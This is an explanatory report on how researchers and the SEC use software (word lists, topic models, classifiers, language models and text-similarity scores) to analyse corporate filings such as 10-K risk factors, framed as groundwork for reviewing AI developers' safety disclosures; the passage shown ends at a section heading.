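# Machine reading of corporate filings in securities regulation, and what it teaches for reviewing AI developers' disclosures

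## What companies file, who reads it, and how software reads text

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must regularly describe their business, finances and risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. For about two decades, researchers and the SEC itself have used software to search these filings for empty language, revealing changes from one year to the next, and signs of accounting fraud. Software helps because the agency receives more text than its staff can read closely, and the people who write it often have good reasons to say little.

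The Disclosure Review Program, part of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, does most of the reading. The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit, *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review Program* (2025), reports that just under 300 employees cover more than 7,400 companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires them to review each company at least once every three years. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 they completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, or roughly eleven per employee per year, in addition to their work on share offerings and mergers.

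The shortage is more in the depth of the reviews than in their number. In an ordinary review, accountants check the financial statements and related disclosures. Accountants and lawyers consider the whole document only "in limited cases", and two of the program's nine industry offices (Energy and Transportation, and Life Sciences) completed no full review of an annual report in the two years. Long narrative sections can therefore go years without a close reading by anyone at the agency. By the time of the audit, 27 of 299 employees had also left or agreed to leave.

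When reviewers find something unclear, they send the company a comment letter with questions, which the SEC later publishes along with the reply. The SEC does not disclose its criteria for choosing filings because, according to its *Filing Review Process*, it wants to protect the integrity of the selection.

### The main filings

The central document is the 10-K, the annual report that every US public company must file. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, collected about 7,000 of them for each reporting year from 2020 to 2024. Item 1 of a 10-K describes the business. Item 1A, the risk factors, lists what could harm the company or its shares. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), managers explain why revenue rose or fell, where the cash came from, and what they expect to change. Item 8 contains the financial statements.

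Companies file shorter quarterly reports between their annual ones. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes to let them report every six months instead. Researchers who use quarterly filings would have fewer texts to compare, though the annual 10-K would remain.

An 8-K is a short report on an important event, due within four business days. Some events, such as bankruptcy, trigger it automatically. For others, the company must first judge whether investors would care. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) gives cybersecurity incidents as an example.

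The S-1 is the registration document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. SEC staff generally read these first-time filings in full, according to LawCast's *The Division of Corporation Finance’s Disclosure Review and Comment Process* (2018), so S-1s get more attention than most 10-Ks. The SEC (2026) counted 208 initial public offerings in the first half of 2026, up from 180 a year earlier. The number of S-1s will differ somewhat, because some companies file one and never complete the sale, and many foreign companies use another form.

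All these documents go into EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system, whose public database anyone can search for free. EDGAR processes about 4,700 filings a day and adds 40,000 new filers in an average year, according to the SEC's *About EDGAR*. That amounts to more than a million filings over some 250 working days. Investment funds and individuals also file there, and 10-Ks make up well under one percent of the total. The SEC's *Number of EDGAR Filings by Form Type* counts public electronic filings back to 1993, so a researcher can follow some companies across three decades.

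### What makes these texts unusual

Corporate filings follow a common layout, unlike newspaper articles and social media posts. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the descriptive parts of a filing, dates from the early 1980s and covers the 10-K, the 8-K and the S-1, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains. Because Item 1A covers the same topic in every 10-K, a program can extract that section from thousands of documents and compare the results. Companies also file again every year, usually by editing last year's text. Researchers can therefore compare each 10-K with the previous one and calculate a similarity score, which measures how many of the same words the two texts share.

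Researchers can also check a filing's prose against the company's accounts, which few other bodies of text allow. An outside auditor examines the financial statements, and their figures carry standard machine-readable tags in a format called XBRL. The auditor gives no opinion on the risk factors or the MD&A, and only has to read them for conflicts with the accounts. But a researcher can still compare cheerful prose with falling cash flow, or find out whether the company later had to correct its numbers.

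Much of what a company must include depends on materiality, a legal test that Strauss and colleagues trace to two Supreme Court decisions. Under *TSC v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how probable it is and how large it would be. A one-in-twenty chance of losing the factory that earns half the profits may well be material, even though the certain loss of a delivery van is not.

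The company makes this judgment first, and competent lawyers can disagree about it. If a 10-K doesn't mention a risk, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the company doesn't face that risk or someone decided it was too small to mention.

### Liability, and what it does to the writing

A company that files false or incomplete statements can face SEC enforcement action and lawsuits from investors, and in serious cases its executives can face criminal charges. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each 10-K. Investors who sue for fraud over a 10-K must generally show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. The standard for an S-1 is stricter, because buyers can recover from the company for a material misstatement without proving intent.

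Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues infer from these penalties that disclosures are generally of high quality. That seems fair for the accounts but doubtful for risk factors, because liability discourages false statements much more than vague ones and can even reward vagueness. US law protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompanied the forecast, although the statutory version of this protection does not cover initial public offerings. Each added warning is therefore a possible defence in court, and it takes almost no effort to write.

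The history of Item 1A supports this. The SEC's first guidance on risk factors, in 1964, asked sellers of speculative securities for "short, concise paragraphs", according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Risk factors became a formal requirement for all offerings in 1982, and in 2005 the SEC extended them to annual and quarterly reports. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Paul Atkins recalled that when he voted for that extension as a commissioner, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Recent filings by the 500 largest US companies average 13 pages on risk, according to a count that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite.

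The SEC's rule already discourages companies from listing generic risks. In 2020 the agency also began requiring a summary from any company whose risk factor section ran past fifteen pages, presumably hoping that companies would shorten the section. Many kept the long version and added the summary, and at many large companies the section grew. Atkins now describes risk factors as disclosure "written by lawyers for lawyers". He has suggested a shared public list of common risks that companies could refer to, and a rule protecting companies that leave out the effects of publicized events likely to affect most businesses.

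Atkins's diagnosis suits his case for lighter disclosure rules, but the advice of corporate lawyers also supports it. Investors have sued companies for describing something that had already happened as only a possibility. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises public companies, recommends in *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* that the risk section, Item 1A, open with a paragraph stating that it contains opinions about possible future risks and no factual assertions about past events. Software that searches Item 1A for what has already gone wrong is therefore searching text from which some lawyers have deliberately removed that information.

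An SEC enforcement action for false accounts is a civil case. The agency alleges that a company, or people who worked for it, misstated the financial results, kept inaccurate books or deceived investors. It can bring the case in federal court or in its own administrative proceedings, and it can seek fines, the return of profits and orders barring individuals from running public companies. Only the Department of Justice can seek prison terms. Many cases settle without the company admitting anything. This is one reason researchers often prefer the wider term "misreporting", which means materially false accounts, whether or not anyone has proved intent.

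Researchers use these cases as a record of who misreported, but the record is incomplete. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Two years earlier, it brought 583 actions and obtained $8.2 billion. The number of actions therefore fell 40 percent in two years, and Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the fall in the latest year alone at 22 percent. The totals include many cases unrelated to company accounts, such as insider trading cases. The number of cases also depends on the agency's staff and priorities as well as on how many companies misreport, so the fall does not show that companies became more honest, and the absence of a case is weak evidence that a company's accounts were sound.

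### Four ways software reads text

Suppose a researcher wants to find companies that depend heavily on a single customer. There are four basic ways to do this, and most studies of corporate filings use one or more of them.

The simplest method is to count words from a list. The researcher chooses the terms, and the program counts them and divides by the document's length so that long filings don't score high merely because they are long. A program could, for example, count "largest customer" and "sole customer" in every 10-K of a given year. The method takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it exactly. How well it works depends on the list. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 filings for terms such as "machine learning" and got over 110,000 matches. They read a random sample of 385 and found only two that did not concern artificial intelligence, so the list had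 high precision, meaning that nearly everything it flagged was a true case. The check covered only passages the list had caught, so, as they acknowledge, it gives no estimate of how many the list missed. A plain count also treats "we depend on our largest customer" and "we no longer depend on our largest customer" the same way.

A topic model needs no list. The program works through a large collection of documents, groups words that tend to occur together, and reports how much of each document concerns each group. In the most common version, latent Dirichlet allocation, the researcher sets the number of topics and the program estimates two things: how likely each word is within each topic, and what share of each document belongs to each topic. Together they give the chance of meeting a word in a document:

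P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

where the sum runs over all the topics. The program adjusts its estimates until the formula fits the actual word counts as well as it can. Run on risk-factor sections, a topic model might group "customer", "contract", "renewal" and "concentration", and report that this group makes up 12 percent of one company's section and 1 percent of another's. That is useful for finding subjects nobody thought to look for. But the groups come without names, so a person has to decide what each one is about, and a different number of topics will produce different groups. The standard model also ignores word order, so it can show that a company writes a lot about customers without showing whether it is about to lose one.

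A trained classifier starts from cases that people have already labelled. For example, analysts could read 1,000 10-Ks, mark each company as dependent on one customer or not, and train a classifier to sort the remaining 6,000. In training, the program looks for the weights that best reproduce the analysts' labels. A simple classifier, logistic regression, turns the features of a document (x₁, x₂ and so on, which might be word counts) into a probability:

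p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each w is the weight on one feature and b is a constant. The researcher then tests the classifier on labelled documents it wasn't trained on, since good performance on the training documents may mostly reflect memorization. The quality of the labels also limits how good the classifier can be. One trained on SEC enforcement actions learns to recognize companies that the SEC caught and chose to pursue, who are not the same group as the companies that misreported.

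The newest method is to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a question in ordinary words. A researcher could supply a 10-K and ask whether any one customer accounts for more than a tenth of revenue, and which sentence supports the answer. This requires no word list or thousand labelled filings, and a capable model can handle negation and paraphrase that a simple word count gets wrong. But its errors are harder to spot because wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones, and its answers can change with the wording of the question or the version of the model. In studies of past filings, if the model's training text included news coverage of a company's collapse, a correct verdict on that company's earlier 10-K may come more from the news than from the filing. Researchers still need people to read a sample of the filings and compare their answers with the model's.

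Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now produce comparable documents under California's SB 53 and similar laws. These include accounts of how they manage severe risks, reports on new models, and incident reports. These documents also need reviewers, who can draw on two decades of research that applied the available tools to corporate filings.

This report starts with the evidence from securities regulation. It covers studies of tone, length and boilerplate (standard wording that would fit many companies), then studies of year-over-year changes, tests of fraud detectors on known cases, and research on machine-readable tagging. Next, it describes how the SEC uses such tools, how companies write once they expect machines to read their filings, and what they say about AI in those filings. It then covers AI developers' documents and the legal duties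 behind them, and assesses what carries over from each technique.

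## Studies that measure tone, length and boilerplate

Early studies of corporate filings mostly counted negative words, assuming that a 10-K with more of them signaled trouble. Many researchers used the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, a word list made for psychology and sociology. Part of its appeal was that they hadn't chosen its words and so couldn't tailor the list to suit their results.

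Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested that list on 50,115 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2008, about 2.5 billion words. By their classification, 73.8 percent of its "negative" hits came from words that usually aren't negative in a financial document, such as "vice", which mostly referred to vice-presidents. Seven words (tax, costs, loss, capital, cost, expense and expenses) produced more than a quarter of the hits, and of these only "loss" is normally bad news.

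Some of these errors, such as counting "tax" as negative, only add noise, because nearly every company uses the word. Others are worse because they vary by industry. "Mine" was the most common "negative" word among coal and precious metals companies, and "cancer" ranked tenth among drug makers. In the 1999 10-K of Coeur d'Alene Mines, "mine" alone made up over a quarter of the words counted as negative. A researcher who linked negative filings to falling share prices might only have found that mining companies had a bad year.

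### A word list for finance

To build a replacement, Loughran and McDonald listed every word in the 10-Ks and considered how a company would most likely use each one that occurred in at least 5 percent of the documents. Their final list had 2,337 negative words, counting inflected forms, and about half were also on the Harvard list. The additions include "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony". They preferred a long list to a short one made by a program that picked the words that best predicted falling share prices, because managers who learned of a short list could avoid the words on it.

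They also made lists for uncertainty, legal disputes, strong modal verbs ("must"), weak modal verbs ("might") and positive tone. They expected little from the positive list, because companies often describe bad news in positive words ("did not benefit") and rarely do the reverse. Their program ignores a positive word if "not" or a similar word appears within the three words before it. This rule doesn't catch an example from the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), a 10-K's warning that competitors "may achieve greater acceptance in the marketplace".

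Loughran and McDonald then sorted the filings into five groups by their proportion of negative words and compared stock returns, relative to the market, over the four days starting with the filing date. With the new list, filings with a higher proportion of negative words had lower returns, while the Harvard list showed no pattern. Word counts from the new lists were also related to trading volume, later volatility, and whether a company was accused of accounting fraud or admitted serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

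These are averages over many thousands of filings, and the effect on returns is tiny. The correlation between negative words and returns was −0.021 with Loughran and McDonald's list and −0.004 with the Harvard list. Squaring the larger correlation shows that the word count alone accounts for about 0.04 percent of the variation in returns. Loughran and McDonald found no evidence that an investor could use either list to predict later returns. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about a company from a high score on its 10-K.

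A different way of counting also rescued much of the Harvard list. Instead of giving every hit the same value, Loughran and McDonald weighted each word in each document:

weight = (1 + log tf) / (1 + log a) × log(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, a is the document's average word count, N is the number of documents, and df is the number of documents that contain the word. The first part keeps a word that occurs a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much as one that occurs once. The last part reduces the weight of words that appear in nearly every document. "Loss" appears in over 90 percent of the filings, and its weight falls by about nine-tenths. "Aggravates" appears only ten times in the collection, and its weight rises about eightfold. With these weights the two lists gave broadly similar results, so a small number of very common words probably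 caused most of the Harvard list's problems.

Even a word list made for finance can become outdated. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* tracked how the words used around a given word changed over the years and found that the Loughran-McDonald negative words became less negative in annual reports. One cause may be the risk factor section, which fills healthy companies' filings with words such as "adverse" and "failure". The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* contains up-to-date lists and gives the year in which a word was removed from a category.

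Language models can take the surrounding words into account, whereas a word list would give "strong" the same value in "strong earnings" and "strong competitors". Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, used FinBERT, a model trained on financial text that scores a passage from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and a neutral sentence about a financial statement scored −0.04. By swapping phrases in and out in every combination and averaging the changes in score, they attributed 0.95 of the 0.98 difference to the word "strong". However, a more accurate measure of tone doesn't show whether the reported earnings are real.

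It is also unclear which part of a 10-K to score. Loughran and McDonald thought managers might reveal more in the MD&A, but its tone tracked returns no better than the whole filing's tone did. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the risk factors, using words that a program learns from market outcomes. It tests against volatility as well as returns, which makes sense because a warning about risk need not predict a loss.

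### How the 10-K doubled in length

The average share of listed negative words in a 10-K rose from about 1.1 percent to 1.7 percent over the fifteen years Loughran and McDonald studied. The rise may be due more to the kinds of text companies were adding than to worsening business.

In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) studied filings from 1996 to 2013. The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000 over that period. They used a 150-topic model to measure how much text each topic contributed each year. Three topics accounted for virtually all of the growth: fair value (estimating what assets would fetch in a sale), internal controls (a company's checks on its own bookkeeping) and risk factors. New requirements from the SEC and the accounting standard-setter explained most of the increase. The filings also became more repetitive,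 less specific and harder to read, and the same three topics contributed substantially to those trends.

The researchers chose the labels themselves, but the match between these three and the rules of the period is unlikely to be chance. The rules don't fully explain the length, though, because large companies' risk sections were still growing long after the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) cites a count by Deloitte and the University of Southern California, in which the average for the S&P 500 rose from just over 12 pages in 2020 to nearly 14 in 2024.

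### Scoring boilerplate and specificity

A filing's length alone doesn't show whether the company has many problems or a cautious lawyer. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, measured boilerplate in annual reports from 42 countries by looking for phrases that many companies share. Their program splits each document into overlapping runs of a few words, usually four, counts how many companies use each run, and marks those above a threshold as boilerplate. A document's score is the share of its words that fall in sentences containing a marked phrase.

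Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured the specificity of a risk factor section by counting its named entities and dividing by its number of words. Named entities are the names of people, places and organizations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, all of which standard software can find.

Both measures are simple enough to work out by hand. Here is a generic risk factor of 24 words:

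"We depend on a limited number of customers, and the loss of any of them could have a material adverse effect on our business."

And here is a specific one of 21 words, from an invented company:

"Halvorsen Foods bought 38% of our output in 2025, and its contract with our Dayton plant ends on June 30, 2027."

The generic sentence contains no named entities, so its specificity is 0. In the specific sentence, eight of the 21 words belong to named entities: two for the customer, one each for the percentage, the year and the city, and three for the date. Its specificity is 8/21, or 0.38. A program that counts entities instead of words would give 5/21, or 0.24. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the researchers counted in the same way.

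For boilerplate, suppose that "a material adverse effect" appears in over three-quarters of all 10-Ks. The generic sentence contains it, so all 24 of its words count as boilerplate. If the specific sentence has no phrase that common, none of its 21 words count. A section made up of these two sentences would be 24/45, or 53 percent, boilerplate.

The Loughran-McDonald list scores the generic sentence as more negative than the specific one, the reverse of what an investor would want. "Loss" and "adverse" make the generic sentence 8 percent negative, about six times the rate of an average 10-K. The specific sentence contains none of the list's negative words, even though it describes a company that could lose over a third of its sales on a known date.

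The newer measures can also easily give misleading scores. If the company added "which could have a material adverse effect on our business" to the sentence about Halvorsen Foods, the program would count the whole sentence as boilerplate, including the customer's name. A sentence about the date and city of the last board meeting would score high on specificity but give investors no information about risk. If Halvorsen Foods had cancelled its contract last month, the score would still be 0.38, because it depends only on the wording.

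### Whether risk factors inform anyone

In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2014) found that risk factors were informative in the first years after the 2005 rule. Critics argue that investors learn nothing from them because the same paragraphs could appear in any company's filing. The researchers grouped risk words by type, such as financial, legal and tax risk, and compared the amount of text on each with other evidence of the risks a company faced. Riskier companies wrote more, and they wrote more about the kinds of risk they had. Market measures of risk also reflected the disclosures, and the gap in knowledge between better- and worse-informed investors narrowed.

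Kravet and Muslu (2013), in *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, counted the sentences in each 10-K that contained risk-related words and compared the count with the same company's count from the previous year. When the count rose, the share price became more volatile after the filing, trading increased, and analysts' revised forecasts spread further apart, so investors apparently noticed the change. The pattern was weaker for changes peculiar to one company than for changes across its whole industry, which gives some support to critics who call these disclosures boilerplate.

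Neither study can isolate the effect of the risk factor section. A 10-K also contains the accounts and the MD&A, and investors may be reacting to those. Comparing a company with itself a year earlier controls for features that don't change, but a company that has just become riskier will probably write more about risk and have a more volatile share price, even if nobody reads what it wrote.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. A standard paragraph on patent lawsuits may be nearly identical in 300 filings and still be informative, because most other companies left it out. Investors can learn from the choice of paragraphs which kinds of risk a company has, and this is roughly what Campbell and colleagues measured. To learn how large a risk is or what would set it off, investors need specifics. Hope, Hu and Lu found that markets reacted more strongly to more specific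 risk factors and that analysts were better able to judge those companies' underlying risk. But companies decide how specific to be, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that chooses to be candid.

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, used a language model to ask how much of a text investors could do without. They had the model behind ChatGPT summarize MD&A sections and transcripts of calls with investors, with no set length, and defined bloat as the share of the text that disappeared:

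bloat = 1 − (length of summary / length of original)

Bloat is the share of a document's length that a summary removes, so a 10,000-word MD&A with a 2,500-word summary has a bloat of 0.75. The tone of the summaries explained share price reactions better than the tone of the originals did. Companies with more bloated disclosures also had larger information gaps between investors, and their share prices reflected news less efficiently.

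This method captures what critics mean by padding better than phrase counting does, because it can detect reworded repetition. But it treats whatever the model drops as bloat, which could include a dull sentence about an unusual loan condition that a lender might consider the most important in the section.

### Why companies write this way

The usual explanation for boilerplate warnings is legal. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts can find that a forecast did not mislead investors if clear warnings came with it. In 1995 Congress added a statutory protection, known as a safe harbor, for forecasts with "meaningful cautionary statements". According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), legal teams advise companies to compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards so that they can use both defenses.

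Boilerplate shouldn't earn this protection, because the warnings have to be meaningful, but a company can't be sure which warnings a court will consider important. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted that a medical products company had tailored its warnings to its business, but let the suit continue because it could not yet tell whether they covered the main risks the company faced when it made its forecast. The decision gives lawyers good reason to add warnings and little reason to remove any.

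Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, report findings that fit this account less neatly. They compared companies at high and low risk of being sued, before and after the SEC made risk factors mandatory in annual reports. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies listed more risks, but they also revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their risk factors gave investors more information about the company's actual risk. After the rule, the other companies caught up in quality, and the high-risk group's disclosures were no longer more informative. So fear of lawsuits seems to have produced better text as well as more of it, at least when companies could choose to stay silent. The New York City Comptroller's Office takes a similar view of the current rules, telling the SEC that "liability drives reliability".

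Regulators and investors have also sued companies for warning that something could happen when it already had. Facebook learned in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. For more than two years afterwards, according to the SEC, Facebook described misuse of user data in its filings as merely a possibility. It paid $100 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case without admitting the allegations. Investors also sued, and a federal appeals court revived part of their suit in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding when such a warning becomes misleading.

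Alphabet, Google's parent company, discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed private user data. It told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 an appeals court allowed a suit over those reports to go ahead, and Alphabet later agreed to settle it for $350 million.

None of the measures above would have caught either company, because even a perfect measure of boilerplate would describe only how companies write. Saying that a data leak "could" happen is misleading only if the company has already had one, and a program that reads only the filings cannot tell whether it has. The evidence was in internal records, and the same is true of risks that a company leaves out of its filings.

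Nasdaq has asked the SEC to state in its rules that risk factors are only forward-looking, much as Gibson Dunn advises companies to state in their filings. That could reduce lawsuits of this kind.

### Attempts to get better text

The SEC has tried to improve risk factors mainly by changing its disclosure requirements. Its 2020 rule required companies to summarize long risk factor sections, disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and put generic risks at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". Page counts continued to grow after the rule.

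Japan provides a better-measured case. In 2019 its Financial Services Agency told companies to describe risks specifically, in plain language and in connection with their business strategy. Aikawa and Yoshida (2026), in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, followed 1,977 listed companies for ten years and compared each one's risk section before and after the change. They adapted the boilerplate measure to Japanese, using eight-word phrases that appear in at least 30 percent of reports, where Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence had used four-word phrases and 75 percent. They also scored how much vocabulary the risk section shared with the section on strategy. The averages were:

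| Measure | 2015–2018 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length, in characters (converted from a log scale) | about 2,100 | about 3,400 |
| Specificity | 0.055 | 0.049 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 7.95 | 7.77 |
| Boilerplate | 0.329 | 0.328 |
| Similarity to the previous year's text | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| Overlap with the strategy section | 0.213 | 0.268 |

Companies wrote much more, revised more, and connected their risks more closely to their strategy. Yet about a third of the text was still boilerplate, and specific details became less frequent relative to its length. Aikawa and Yoshida conclude that companies changed what they disclosed more than how they described it.

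The fall in specificity was probably less serious than it looks. Specificity is the ratio of names, dates and figures to total text, and it fell by about a tenth while the typical section grew by over 60 percent. By a rough calculation, the typical section therefore contained some 45 percent more of these details than before. That helps an analyst with search software, but may not help a person reading from start to finish. The study has no comparison group of companies unaffected by the reform, and most of the later years overlap with the COVID-19 pandemic and its aftermath. However, length and revision had already changed sharply in the first year of the reform, before the pandemic could have had much effect.

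In the United States, Atkins linked each of his two reform ideas to a possible purpose of the risk factors section. The shared list of common risks would suit a section meant to inform investors, and the protection for leaving out publicized events would suit one meant to defend against lawsuits.

Moving common paragraphs from the 10-K to a shared list would lower the filing's boilerplate score and raise its specificity score, even if the company added no new facts. The investment arm of Norway's central bank objected to such a list, telling the SEC that when a risk is common to many industries, investors most need to know how each company is exposed and what it plans to do. CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, agreed with companies that boilerplate written out of fear of lawsuits doesn't help investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosures with a general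 list.

Companies and their advisers mostly wanted legal protection. The US Chamber of Commerce supported a safe harbor for events that would affect most companies. The law firm Jones Day suggested treating risk factors as management's opinion, so that investors would have to prove either that managers didn't believe what they wrote or that they left out facts. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Law that changes to disclosure and litigation have to go together, because otherwise companies will still have a reason to write long warnings. The legal incentives described above support her view, though Nelson and Pritchard's results suggest that investors could also lose some of the better text if liability were weakened.

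As of early December 2026, the SEC had not proposed a new rule on the content of risk factors. Atkins opened a review of all of Regulation S-K in January, with comments due by April 13 (*Chairman Atkins Seeks Comment on Regulation S-K*, 2026). In May the agency proposed easier share offerings and disclosure duties that vary more with a company's size and maturity (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements*, 2026). In July Atkins raised the possibility of a "materiality overlay" on every disclosure requirement (PLI, *SEC Chairman Atkins Remarks at the Society for Corporate Governance Conference*, 2026), which would presumably change little for risk factors because the rules already limit them to material risks. The SEC's latest proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (November 13, 2026), deals with executive pay and does not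 change Item 105, the part of Regulation S-K that governs risk factors.

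## Studies of year-over-year changes and later outcomes

Most of the measures described so far score a filing by itself. Researchers have also asked whether investors can use the amount of editing from one year's 10-K to the next to predict what will happen to the company, since a lawyer or manager who changes a sentence tends to have a reason.

### Measuring how much a text changed

The two most common similarity scores both ignore word order, and both run from 0 (no words in common) to 1. Cosine similarity compares how often each word occurs in the two texts:

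cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the first text, bᵢ is the number of times it occurs in the second, and the sums run over every word found in either. Jaccard similarity counts each word only once, however often it occurs:

Jaccard = (different words found in both texts) / (different words found in either text)

Suppose a company changes "We may experience failures of our systems" to "We have experienced failures of our systems". Each sentence has seven different words, and five appear in both: "we", "failures", "of", "our" and "systems". The cosine similarity is 5 / (√7 × √7) = 5/7, or about 0.71. The two sentences use nine different words between them, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/9, or about 0.56.

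These scores suggest a big change only because the sentences are so short. If the same edit were the only change in a risk factor section of 10,000 words, the cosine similarity would be 9,998/10,000, or 0.9998, even if the section never repeated a word. In real text, which repeats words constantly, it would be even closer to 1. The Jaccard score might be exactly 1, because a section that long probably contains "may", "have", "experience" and "experienced" elsewhere, so the edit would not change the set of words it uses.

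A company that goes from warning that its systems could fail to admitting that they did can get a higher similarity score than a company that merely renames forty products. Studies that use these scores therefore assume that important edits usually come with a lot of other rewriting.

### From Brown and Tucker to *Lazy Prices*

Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, compared each company's MD&A with the previous year's. According to the summary in *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), changes in the text correlated with changes in the company's performance and liquidity, and share prices moved more around the filing date when the MD&A had changed more. But over the years, MD&As grew longer and more similar to the previous year's text, and the price response weakened. Brown and Tucker thought this suggested the MD&A had become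 less useful.

Another possibility is that the changes still mattered but investors had stopped noticing them. If so, prices should move later, when the news comes out some other way. Cohen and colleagues tested this.

"Lazy Prices" uses about 87,000 annual reports and 258,000 quarterly ones (10-Qs), filed between 1995 and 2014, with exhibits and tables of figures removed. It compares each report with the same company's report for the same period a year earlier, so that seasonal differences, such as those between a toy maker's spring and Christmas quarters, don't count as changes. Besides cosine and Jaccard similarity, it uses two other measures. Minimum edit distance is the fewest additions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other. The "simple" measure works like Track Changes in Microsoft Word. It counts the words in added, deleted and altered passages and divides by the average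 length of the two documents. The paper rescales the results so that 1 always means the texts are identical.

The four measures often identify different companies as having changed their filings. The correlation between the cosine and simple scores is only about 0.2, so a finding that holds for all four is less likely to come from a quirk in one formula.

Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five equal groups by how similar their filings were to the previous year's. They then simulated buying shares in the group that changed least ("non-changers") and selling short the group that changed most ("changers"). Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Each company entered the portfolio in the month after its filing and stayed for three months. If the edits carried no information, the two groups should have earned about the same.

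The non-changers did better by 34 to 58 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month, or about 4 to 7 percent a year. These figures are value-weighted, so large companies count for more. The range covers the four measures, before and after adjusting for known influences on returns such as company size. The highest figure came from the simple measure and has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.59. Researchers conventionally treat a t-statistic above about 2 as unlikely to be chance.

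### Where the 188 comes from

The abstract of *Lazy Prices* gives a much larger figure, "up to 188 basis points" a month, or over 22 percent a year. That figure comes from one narrow test that used only the risk factor section and Jaccard similarity, weighted companies equally regardless of size, and adjusted for five known influences on returns. *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary for general readers, instead gives 34 to 58 basis points a month, which is the better figure to remember.

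The results by section, all with Jaccard similarity and the same five adjustments, show how unusual the 188 is:

| Text compared | Equal-weighted, basis points a month (t) | Value-weighted, basis points a month (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 42 (4.31) | 46 (3.44) |
| Risk factors | 188 (2.76) | 156 (2.57) |
| MD&A | 20 (2.81) | 33 (2.02) |
| Legal proceedings | 25 (1.93) | 5 (0.21) |
| Market risk (Item 7A) | 19 (2.60) | 38 (2.37) |
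| Other information | 40 (2.30) | 43 (1.20) |

The estimate for risk factors is about four times the one for the whole report, but it is much less precise and has a lower t-statistic. It is even weaker with the other similarity measures. Three of the eight versions of the risk factor test with five adjustments (four measures, each weighted both ways) are not significant at conventional levels. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the test on 2003 to 2014 alone, the estimate fell from 188 to 111. The SEC did not require risk factors in annual reports until 2005, so the results for earlier years presumably rest on a minority of companies that included them anyway. The researchers call the results by section suggestive rather than definitive.

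The MD&A changes more from year to year than any other section, probably because managers have the most freedom there, but changes in the risk factors better predict later returns. That fits the idea that lawyers alter a warning only when they have to. Whether risk factors are more predictive is not settled, though. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?*, which scored tone instead of change, found that whole filings beat risk factors alone by 2 to 5 percentage points at classifying later returns and volatility for groups of technology companies. Risk factors alone did better for Nvidia, the only company it tested individually.

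### What a telling change looks like

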